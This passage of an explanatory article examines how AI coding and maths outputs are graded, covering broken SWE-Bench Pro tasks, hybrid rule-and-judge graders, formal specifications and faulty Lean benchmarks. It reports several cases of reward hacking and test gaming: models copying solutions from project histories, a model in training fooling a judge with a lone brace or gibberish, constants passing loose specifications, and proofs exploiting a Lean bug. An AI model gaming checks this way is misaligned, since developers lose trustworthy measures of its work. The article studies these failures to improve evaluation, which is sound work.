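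Tests like these can reward a model for knowing details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that had not seen Django's release notes could have written an equally good solution and failed.

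OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis.

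The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. These percentages are of the whole public benchmark and count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although neither review covered them.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, misleading descriptions, and tests with low coverage. The Pylint and SymPy problems illustrate the first two.

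A task description is misleading when the tests contradict it. In one task, which The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies as coming from the OpenLibrary project, a program converts table-of-contents entries to text. The description's examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the examples fails.

Low test coverage causes false acceptances, which the previous section covers. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 tasks done with help from Anthropic's Claude, describes one such task from the forum software NodeBB. Users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address, so a program that requires one can pass. The post also describes a faulty test from the project Flipt, which had implemented its "is not one of" operator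 as if it meant "is one of". The benchmark copied the tests from before the correction. They require "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so a correct program fails and one with the original bug passes.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Low coverage was the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so it can't explain all of these passes. Some models may have guessed the missing details or remembered the fix. Others cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June 2026 after it discovered this.

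In both audits, people or language models judged whether the tests were right. Under the policy in the argument, developers instead use the tests to check the judge, and record an error by the judge when it approves a program that fails them. On the Pylint problem, that policy would have led a developer to mark down every judge that recognised a working solution.

### Letting a judge overrule a rejection

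A learned judge can remedy this because it can read the question and recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It covers answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, and reports on 168 cases in which Math-Verify and a judge based on OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Human labels showed that the judge was right in 158 of them (94.05%). These are the kind of disputes that the check is supposed to settle, although the sample excludes cases where both were wrong, and Math-Verify does better on simpler answers.

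A judge that compares answers with references doesn't have to be large. Chen and colleagues trained a family of such judges, called xVerify. On the mathematics questions in their human-labelled test set, Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time, and the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, was right 94.6%. The gap was smaller on datasets that xVerify had not seen in training, where Math-Verify was right 87.7% of the time and the xVerify model 91.9%.

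Judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's index is 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

A hybrid sends the judge only the answers that the rule has rejected. Suppose the rule rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones. Of the answers the rule rejects, the judge also rejects a share r′ of the correct ones and accepts a share a′ of the wrong ones. The hybrid's false rejection rate is r × r′, and its false acceptance rate is a + (1 − a)a′. With r = 10%, a = 0, r′ = 40% and a′ = 5%, false rejections fall from 10% to 4% and false acceptances rise from 0 to 5%. Youden's index rises only from 0.90 to 0.91.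 The judge can only turn rejections into acceptances, so the benefit depends on how rarely it accepts a wrong answer.

Hybrids of a rule-based check and a learned judge do well on fixed data. On the hardest of the four mathematics datasets used by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify alone had a recall of 0.88. Adding general-verifier, a judge that another team had trained to check answers, raised recall to 0.98 and lowered precision only from 0.988 to 0.980.

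The results of training were less predictable. Huang and colleagues first paired Math-Verify with a judge, an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the combined verdicts. The trained model averaged 57.3 over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when Math-Verify was used alone. They then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the judge's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, so training with it should have produced a better model.

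Training with the fine-tuned judge showed no obvious problem for about 450 steps. Then the judge's rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the same outputs fell. The model in training had learned to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepted as correct, such as a single opening brace or a long run of gibberish. Its best average was 55.6, barely above the result without a judge, and its accuracy later collapsed. The judge had become better at grading the answers in the fixed dataset, but that dataset contained few answers like a lone brace, and training pushed the model toward producing them.

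The table compares the hybrids with the rule alone. The first two rows are from Xu and colleagues, whose judge, TinyV, also has 1.5 billion parameters. The rest are from Huang and colleagues.

| Training run and judge | Rule alone | Rule, then judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TinyV | 51.8 | 54.5 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TinyV | 57.2 | 60.0 | +2.8 |
| DeepScaleR mathematics data, off-the-shelf judge | 55.0 | 57.3 | +2.3 |
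| DeepScaleR mathematics data, fine-tuned judge | 55.0 | 55.6 | +0.6 |
| Skywork mathematics data, general-verifier | 58.7 | 60.6 | +1.9 |
| Skywork mathematics data, fine-tuned judge | 58.7 | 55.5 | −3.2 |
| General science data, general-verifier | 41.4 | 45.0 | +3.6 |
| General science data, fine-tuned judge | 41.4 | 35.9 | −5.5 |

The successful hybrids gained two to four points. TinyV added 6% overhead to training, and the off-the-shelf judge added 25.7% to training time. The worst result was 35.9, below the model's score of 36.4 before any training. The largest gain came on science questions, where the rule rejected the most correct answers.

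TinyV's gains are also narrower than the averages suggest. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 10 points on one of the four benchmarks, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to compare. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for that model and 1.6 for the second model. These averages may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier scored those three benchmarks and could have rejected correct answers in unusual forms. Still, the small gains fit a result that Gupta and Joshi cite, in which xVerify was much more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed data but only 0.8 points better as a source of rewards.

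Some judges are much harder to fool than others. Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and confident preambles. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict were the most vulnerable, and one of them accepted 77.9% of one kind of fake. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, accepted at most 1.1% of any main kind of fake. Huang and colleagues suggest that fake answers can steer a judge's written reasoning, so a judge that writes none is harder to mislead. When they used this xVerify model in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

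That was a single run with a fairly small model. The model also didn't exploit the off-the-shelf judge during training, even though that judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time in the same probes. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model was too weak to discover this flaw, in which case a stronger one might.

Developers can also use a judge to repair the check before training begins, as OpenAI's audits did for tests. The judge looks for correct outputs that the check rejected, people confirm them, and somebody fixes the rule or the task. Because the judge doesn't score the model during training, the model cannot learn to exploit the judge's errors. Such repairs would fix many of the faults in this section. A line of code can strip a trailing full stop, and a task description can name `get_annotation`. Even the angle problem can be fixed by asking for the answer in radians.

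## Formal specifications of programs

A test suite is finite, so a wrong program can pass it. A proof from a program verifier such as Verus, however, covers every input that the specification admits. The verifier would therefore reject the flawed binary search if the specification is faithful, even if nobody thought to test the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

The guarantee depends on the third premise, that the check matches what the person who set the task wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The proof that the program meets the specification is valid, but the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

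Such omissions occur in real verified systems. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a distributed system written in the verification language Dafny. IronFleet executed each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the broken version still passed verification.

### Soundness and completeness

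A specification's precondition determines the set P of inputs it allows, and its postcondition determines, for each input x, the set Q(x) of outputs it accepts. The task itself has a set D of valid inputs and, for each x in D, a set R(x) of acceptable outputs. Agarwal and colleagues define soundness and completeness as inclusions between these sets.

| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| **Precondition** | P ⊆ D: it admits no invalid input | D ⊆ P: it admits every valid input |
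| **Postcondition** | Q(x) ⊆ R(x) for every x in D: it accepts no wrong output | R(x) ⊆ Q(x) for every x in D: it accepts every correct output |

A specification is faithful when all four inclusions hold. (Usage varies. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, which the table calls completeness.)

The inclusions D ⊆ P and Q(x) ⊆ R(x) are enough to prevent false acceptances. Any valid input x is in D and therefore in P, so a verified program returns something in Q(x), which is in R(x) and therefore correct. By the same reasoning, P ⊆ D and R(x) ⊆ Q(x) ensure that every correct program meets the specification, although the verifier may still fail to find the proof. A sound postcondition and a complete precondition therefore keep wrong programs out, whereas a precondition that is only sound can let them in.

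A developer who only wants to keep wrong programs out therefore does not need a fully faithful specification. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) makes this point about any formula that serves as a guarantee. The formula must exclude everything unacceptable, but it may also exclude some acceptable cases. With such a specification, some correct programs fail.

### Four flawed specifications of the search task

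Agarwal and colleagues give four specifications of the search task, each of which violates one of the inclusions.

| Flaw | Violated inclusion | Effect on programs |
|---|---|---|
| Requires a strictly increasing array | D ⊆ P | Certifies the flawed binary search |
| Admits unsorted arrays | P ⊆ D | Blocks correct binary searches |
| Forbids the answer -1 | R(x) ⊆ Q(x) | Blocks every program |
| Drops "leftmost" | Q(x) ⊆ R(x) | Certifies the flawed binary search |

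A strictly increasing array has no repeated values, so k occurs at most once and any position of k is also the leftmost. The flawed binary search is therefore correct on such arrays, and Verus can certify it even though the postcondition still states the leftmost-position requirement word for word. Someone who reviewed only the postcondition would find nothing wrong. When a user then searches 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 for 20, the proof does not apply, and the program returns index 2 instead of 1.

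The specification that admits unsorted arrays requires only that the array has its stated length. A correct binary search fails verification because it relies on the elements being sorted. On the array 3, 2, 3 with k = 3, it looks at position 1, finds 2, moves right and returns position 2, although the leftmost 3 is at position 0. A left-to-right scan passes because it works in any order. This specification certifies no wrong program, but it accepts the slow solution and rejects the fast one.

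If the specification forbids -1, no output satisfies it for the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 with k = 24. Silva and colleagues call such a specification infeasible. No program that always returns an answer can be verified against it, so a developer will at least notice that something is wrong.

Without "leftmost", the postcondition accepts positions 1, 2 and 3 for k = 20 in the same array, and the flawed program verifies again. If a judge correctly objected that repeated values will break that program, the developer would have a machine-checked proof that would appear to refute the objection, under either this specification or the one that requires strictly increasing arrays.

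### Vacuous specifications

A specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it. This happens when no input meets the precondition, as with `requires false`, or when every output meets the postcondition, as with `ensures true`. An evaluation that checks only outputs will miss a vacuous precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted all the correct test outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, but whose precondition admitted none of the required inputs. They built it as a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often models make this error.

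Specifications that constrain the output, but not enough, are much more common. Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input. One of their example programs should return the minimum number of rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. Their tool proves that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also verifies against it and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. For the ladder example, the second program always returns 0, while the original returns 462 on the input the tool found. Of 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications.

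A weak specification is sometimes appropriate, since some tasks allow several answers. A specification that allows only one output may allow the wrong one. For example, one that required the rightmost position of k would be as strong as the faithful specification but wrong on every array where k is repeated.

Loose specifications also affect training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), models received full reward for returning a constant that satisfied a loose postcondition, or for calling a helper function that already contained the solution. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives zero reward for `ensures true` and `requires false`, because a vacuous specification that verifies could otherwise receive a higher reward than a meaningful attempt that doesn't. *ExVerus* (2026) reports signs of the same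 problem in many tasks of an existing Verus dataset. It filtered the tasks by majority vote over five responses from a language model and kept 67.

### Running specifications on test cases

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often language models write faithful specifications. Their benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, a model received the statement, fixed input and output types, and two empty functions to fill in for the precondition and postcondition. It also received three sample tests, all of which a specification should accept. The model could use Verus and a command line, and had a budget of 75 minutes and $2.50.

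A Verus specification is a logical formula that normally can't be run. Agarwal and colleagues extended a feature of Verus that compiles specifications into ordinary Rust functions. For each test case, their grader first tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If it can prove neither, it compiles and runs the specification.

The test cases cover all four inclusions. On average, a problem has 80 valid inputs that the precondition should accept, 21 invalid inputs that it should reject, 78 correct outputs that the postcondition should accept and 55 wrong outputs that it should reject. Official contest tests supply many of the valid inputs and correct outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants write to make a rival's program fail after it has passed the official tests. A hack that Codeforces rules invalid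 becomes an invalid input. If the hack is valid and the program answers it wrongly, that answer becomes a wrong output.

A specification counted as faithful only if it handled every test case correctly:

| Model | All test cases | Only cases it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5–25.5% | 24.8–31.8% |

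The right-hand column shows what the scores would have been without any invalid inputs or wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex would have gained 19 points because many of its specifications were too loose. For example, one model's specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, although the problem required pairs without one.

The difficulty of the problems explains only part of the failures. Agarwal and colleagues had comparable programming results for 187 of the problems that GPT-5.3-Codex specified incorrectly, and the model had solved 153 of those in Python. Most of the problems were also possible to specify, since for at least 86% of them, at least one of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test case.

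Newer models do better, at least on other benchmarks. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write specifications in Lean. The share of their 300 test problems solved within four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a learned judge in place of the tests. It missed 26% of the failures that execution caught (the 49 of 191 mentioned earlier). The judge was GPT-5.3-Codex assessing its own specifications, so it may have repeated its earlier misreadings. The comparison also favours the tests, because they determined which specifications counted as faulty, and the judge would get no credit for detecting a fault that they missed.

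### What a verifier's acceptance is worth

When a model writes the specification as well as the proof, a verifier's acceptance is weaker evidence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how much weaker. They ran four systems for generating specifications, with five language models between them, on 762 tasks. This produced 13,716 files, each meant to contain a program, a specification and a proof. Verus accepted 7,134, of which 7,081 contained a function to evaluate. Wang, Jiang and colleagues then applied three checks to these:

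- Verus tried to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true.
- A test suite supplied valid inputs with correct outputs, valid inputs with wrong outputs, and invalid inputs.
- Verus tried to prove the generated specification equivalent to a reference specification.

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. The tests alone rejected 23.6%. Of the files that passed every available test, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Complete vacuity was rare, with 104 cases (1.5%).

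A failed proof of equivalence doesn't establish a difference, because the solver may have stopped without reaching an answer. For more than half of the files that failed a check, failed proofs were the only evidence of a defect. Test failures or proofs of vacuity confirmed a defect in 44.7% of the files that failed a check, which is about 24% of all accepted files. Measured against the references, the share of accepted specifications with a defect is therefore between 24% and 58%.

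Comparing systems by acceptance rate can also be misleading. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's specifications had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also tested the test suites themselves by making 943 small changes, each in a known direction, to specifications they had proved equivalent to the reference. The suites caught 391 of the 394 changes that narrowed a precondition, as requiring strictly increasing arrays does, and 163 of the 224 that deleted a clause from a postcondition, as dropping "leftmost" does. A suite catches such a deletion only if it includes a wrong output that the remaining clauses allow. For the search task, that output would be a position of k other than the leftmost.

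### Specifications that copy a faulty program

A developer may want a specification for an existing program to check whether the program is correct. The model then has two sources, the requirement and the code, which conflict if the code is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 contest problems, of which 500 programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote specifications for the verifier Frama-C. If a specification is faithful to the requirement, a wrong program should fail verification against it.

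Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that the study classified as faithful (24.3% to 26.0%, depending on the model). The classification, which came from running each specification on up to 40 tests, is approximate and agreed only moderately with human analysis (Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.57). It also left 42% of GPT-5.5's syntactically valid specifications unclassified, so the true share for that model may be higher.

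Between 33 and 83 wrong programs per model passed verification. In some cases the specification was too weak to expose the fault. More often it was "misled", Wang, Chen and colleagues' term for a specification that describes the program's wrong behaviour as the requirement. Misled specifications accounted for 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases. For the search task, a misled specification would require "a position of k", because that is what the flawed program returns.

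The study also compared verification with HoarePrompt, a learned judge that describes in plain language what is true at each point in a program before giving a verdict. The table lists both as graders. The Frama-C rows cover all 1,403 programs, and the HoarePrompt rows cover 557 of them.

| Grader | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frama-C, specifications by GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 0.22 |
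| Frama-C, specifications by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 0.08 |
| Frama-C, specifications by GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 0.05 |
| HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 6.4% | 0.81 |
| HoarePrompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.5% | 24.9% | 0.54 |
| HoarePrompt with GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 20.2% | 0.40 |

With each model, the judge separated correct programs from wrong ones far better than the verifier did. The verifier erred mainly by rejecting correct programs. GPT-5.5 wrote syntactically valid specifications for 384 of the 500 correct programs, but Frama-C completed the proof for only 126. The study turned off the models' reasoning modes for writing specifications, which probably lowered these figures.

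Feedback from the verifier helped less reliably when the program was wrong. On correct programs, all three models succeeded more often after several rounds of feedback, and GPT-5.5's successes rose from 110 to 166. On wrong programs, the number of faithful specifications rose from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but fell from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5. A model can't tell from a failed proof alone whether the program or the specification is at fault, so it may change a faithful specification until it matches the faulty code.

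### Comparing a specification with the requirement

A learned judge can also compare the specification with the requirement. Usually, one model reads both. Amster and colleagues argue that this biases the verdict, because a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting. In their tool, claimcheck, one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model, which doesn't see the specification, compares the translation with the requirement.

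In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the specification keeps positions 0 up to but not including length − 1. The translation describes this as all elements except the last, which makes the mismatch with the requirement easy to see.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs, each matching a requirement with a formal text. The formal text is a Dafny specification in 362 pairs and a theorem statement in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq in the rest. Most of the defective pairs come from deliberate edits, so a judge could do well just by detecting edits. To prevent this, about a third of all pairs contain rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged. All 182 defective Dafny pairs still verify, so a verifier's acceptance would not help find them.

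The score is the average of the share of faithful pairs that a method confirms and the share of defective pairs that it disputes. On the Dafny pairs, a single model that saw both texts scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when its prompt included a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors. Claimcheck scored 93.1%. (Youden's index, which is twice the score minus one, is 0.68 for the single model without the list and 0.86 for claimcheck.) Across the four languages, claimcheck beat the single model with the list by 4.2 to 6.0 points. When the translating model could see the requirement, the share of defects found fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which supports the explanation that the requirement biases the reading.

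These results used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the single model with the list scored 95.6% on the Dafny pairs. A version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the specification scored 95.3%. So hiding the requirement seems to compensate for a weakness that stronger judges mostly don't have. However, the pairs are all short, and neither method has been shown to handle specifications many pages long.

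### Who checks the specification

Tests, references and judges used to check a specification can contain errors, so they need checking too, which leads to a regress. Wang, Yuan and colleagues' pipeline produced specifications for 3,037 problems and required each specification to pass a set of tests and several language model judges. Each specification had two versions of its postcondition, one to read and one to run. Attempts to prove the two versions equivalent still exposed errors in 31 problems. People then reviewed 300 of the problems in full and found errors in 21, or 7%. In nine cases, both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the task, which proving them equivalent could not have revealed.

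Reference specifications have errors too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 of their 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective. One reference, for a function that finds the minimum of an array, did not require the result to be an element of the array. Eleven generated specifications did require this, and the comparison had marked all eleven as different from the reference. After the reference was repaired, ten of them proved equivalent to it.

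According to Lahiri, the underlying difficulty is that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct, because the user's intent exists only in the user's head.

Verification is still useful despite the regress, because a wrong program passes only if the specification fails to rule out its particular fault. Omitting "leftmost" from a specification does no harm if the program returns the leftmost position anyway. If different people write the program and the specification, it should be fairly uncommon for a fault in one to match a gap in the other. A match becomes likely when one model writes both from the same misreading, or derives the specification from the code.

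Supporters of verification also reply that the regress can end with a person, because a specification can be shorter and easier to review than the program. In the search task, for example, the specification defines a leftmost position in two clauses, while a reviewer of the program has to follow the loop and its boundaries. Nobody needs to read the proof, which can be long. The median proof of correctness for Wang, Yuan and colleagues' 300 test problems was about 160 lines.

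A formal specification helps when someone can describe the result without describing how to compute it. Wang, Chen and colleagues give a counterexample in which a rhombus of cells grows by one layer at each step. The program counts the cells with a single formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. A specification that follows the requirement needs a recursive definition of the rhombus, which is longer than the program, and Frama-C could not complete the proof. A specification derived from the code repeats the formula and verifies at once, but reviewing it takes as much work as reviewing the program.

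The reviewer also has to notice what a specification omits. Lahiri cites a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays. It requires every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, although an empty result always satisfies it. Silva and colleagues found 19 specifications mislabelled in this way among 218 that people had classified by hand. All were short enough to read in full. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that 17 trained students rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but ratings do not show whether a reader would catch an omission.

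Specifications are easier to review when they use terms the user already knows. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Their system translates the request into a formal query that reads almost like English. The user confirms the query, and a verifier checks the generated program against it. On 21 tasks, the system verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The approach relies on a narrow domain with a fixed set of operations, and it can't supply details the user never mentioned. For example, a user may ask for a file without specifying who should own it, so a program can match the confirmed query and still do something the user did not want.

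Lahiri proposes a research programme, intent formalisation, to address this gap between what users mean and what they write down. It aims to translate informal requests into anything a machine can check, from a few tests to complete specifications. For example, a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and one test is enough to specify which. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct assessments of AI-written code from 40% to 84%.

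For the search task, such a tool could run the correct and the flawed program on 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and ask the user whether the answer for k = 20 should be 1. The user would not have to read a specification or think of repeated values unprompted. But the question only comes up if the candidate programs handle repeated values differently, and producing enough varied candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs. Lahiri lists this among the open problems, along with specifications for concurrent systems and for changes to existing software, where the user also wants everything else to stay the same.

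## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics

A faithful specification should be easier to write in mathematics than in software. A theorem often fits in one sentence, mathematicians agree on what its terms mean, and it doesn't have to be compatible with an existing system. Once someone has stated the theorem in Lean, the kernel checks any proof of it, so people often treat a benchmark of Lean problems as if it needed no further checking.

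Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, dispute this by following a problem from its source to the published score:

1. Somebody takes an informal problem from a contest, a textbook or a paper. The problem may already be ambiguous or false.
2. A person or a model translates it into a Lean statement.
3. The model under evaluation receives the statement and writes a proof.
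4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the Lean statement. This is the only step that the kernel certifies.
5. An evaluation program counts the accepted proofs and reports a score.

The fifth step can fail even when the kernel works correctly. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the search command `apply?` let Lean report success even though the finished theorem had never reached the kernel. At least three published solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. But most of the faults that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found arise at the second step.

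### Faults in the statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, using small programs that look for common hazards. One hazard is subtraction of natural numbers, which in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. For each subtraction a − b, one program tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and it reports a finding if it cannot. Other programs look for division by zero (Lean defines the result as zero), hypotheses that contradict one another, and specific numbers that refute the theorem.

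The audit produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them there is also a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Versions audited | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 773 | 36 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 149 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing the 4,833 findings by the roughly 10,000 problems would not give an error rate. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements, split differently into training and test sets, so their 74 findings are counted twice. One statement can also trigger several warnings, so ProverBench has 370 findings for 325 problems. Most findings are only suspicions, because the condition that makes a subtraction safe may be present in a form the program doesn't recognise. When a language model reviewed the warnings on ProverBench, it dismissed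 35% of them.

The programs also miss faults unrelated to arithmetic. In a 1983 Olympiad problem, contestants must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F leave out the second part, and a search for risky subtractions can't detect the omission.

The 398 certified cases are better supported, but half of them (199) come from the use of axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so if a file declares a claim as an axiom, a model can "prove" the claim by citing it.

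Omitting a hypothesis can make a formal statement false and therefore unprovable. In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, 997 points are given in the plane, the midpoint of every pair is coloured red, and contestants must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. Any contestant would assume that the 997 points are distinct, but an early Lean version in CombiBench did not require this. If all the points coincide, there is only one midpoint, so that version is false.

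The same version had a second error, with the opposite effect. It also paired each point with itself, so the original points counted as red too. For 997 equally spaced points on a line, distinct pairs have exactly 1,991 midpoints, but the Lean version would have given 1,993. Adding only the requirement that the points be distinct would have left the problem slightly easier than the original. The corrected version fixes both errors.

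The subtraction hazard spoils a much simpler problem in FormalMath. Let M be the set of numbers of the form a² + 1, and N the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The problem is to show that N contains all of M and something more. This is true, because b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, just as M does, and also 1 (from b = 2). The Lean version declares b to be a natural number, which changes the first three values:

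| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 over the integers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in the Lean version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

N no longer contains the number 2, but M does, so the claim is false. A reviewer could easily miss this because the formula in the Lean file looks just like the one in the textbook.

Both of these statements are impossible to prove, but other faults make a statement too easy. Another early CombiBench problem concerned an infinite periodic word and was meant to specify that N is its shortest period, by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. Zero is smaller than N, and every word matches itself after a shift of zero letters, so no word meets the requirement. The theorem is therefore vacuous, like a program specification whose precondition admits no input, and a model can prove it without any combinatorics.

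Statements that are impossible to prove lower a model's score, and statements that are weaker than intended raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults, on which two theorem-proving models had scored zero. After they corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Repairs to ProofNet's weakened statements instead reduced the tested models' pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score does not show that its statements are sound.

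Learned judges can help find these faults, mainly as a first filter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two language models 92 problems with known labels and asked about six kinds of fault in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Both models did best at spotting wrong definitions and much worse at spotting claims mistranslated into Lean.

### Erdős problem 124

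In the benchmark examples, everyone could agree on what the informal problem meant. Agreement is harder with the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left over a thousand of them in his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

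Problem 124 is about sums of powers. It starts with a set of bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

The difficulty depends on whether each base's powers start with d⁰ = 1 or with d itself. If they start with 1, the proof is short. The list for 3, 4 and 7, in increasing order, begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By Brown's criterion, a standard result, such a list produces every positive integer if it starts with 1 and no later entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1. Let x be any later entry. For each base d, the powers that come before x add up to (q − 1)/(d − 1), where q is the next power of d and is at least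 x. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1 and the criterion holds.

If the powers start with d, this argument fails, because the list for 3, 4 and 7 can't produce 1 or 2. The question is then whether every number past some point can be produced, with the extra condition that the bases have no common factor. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked this harder version in a 1996 paper. Two problem collections from 1997 contain the easier version, under Erdős's name alone.

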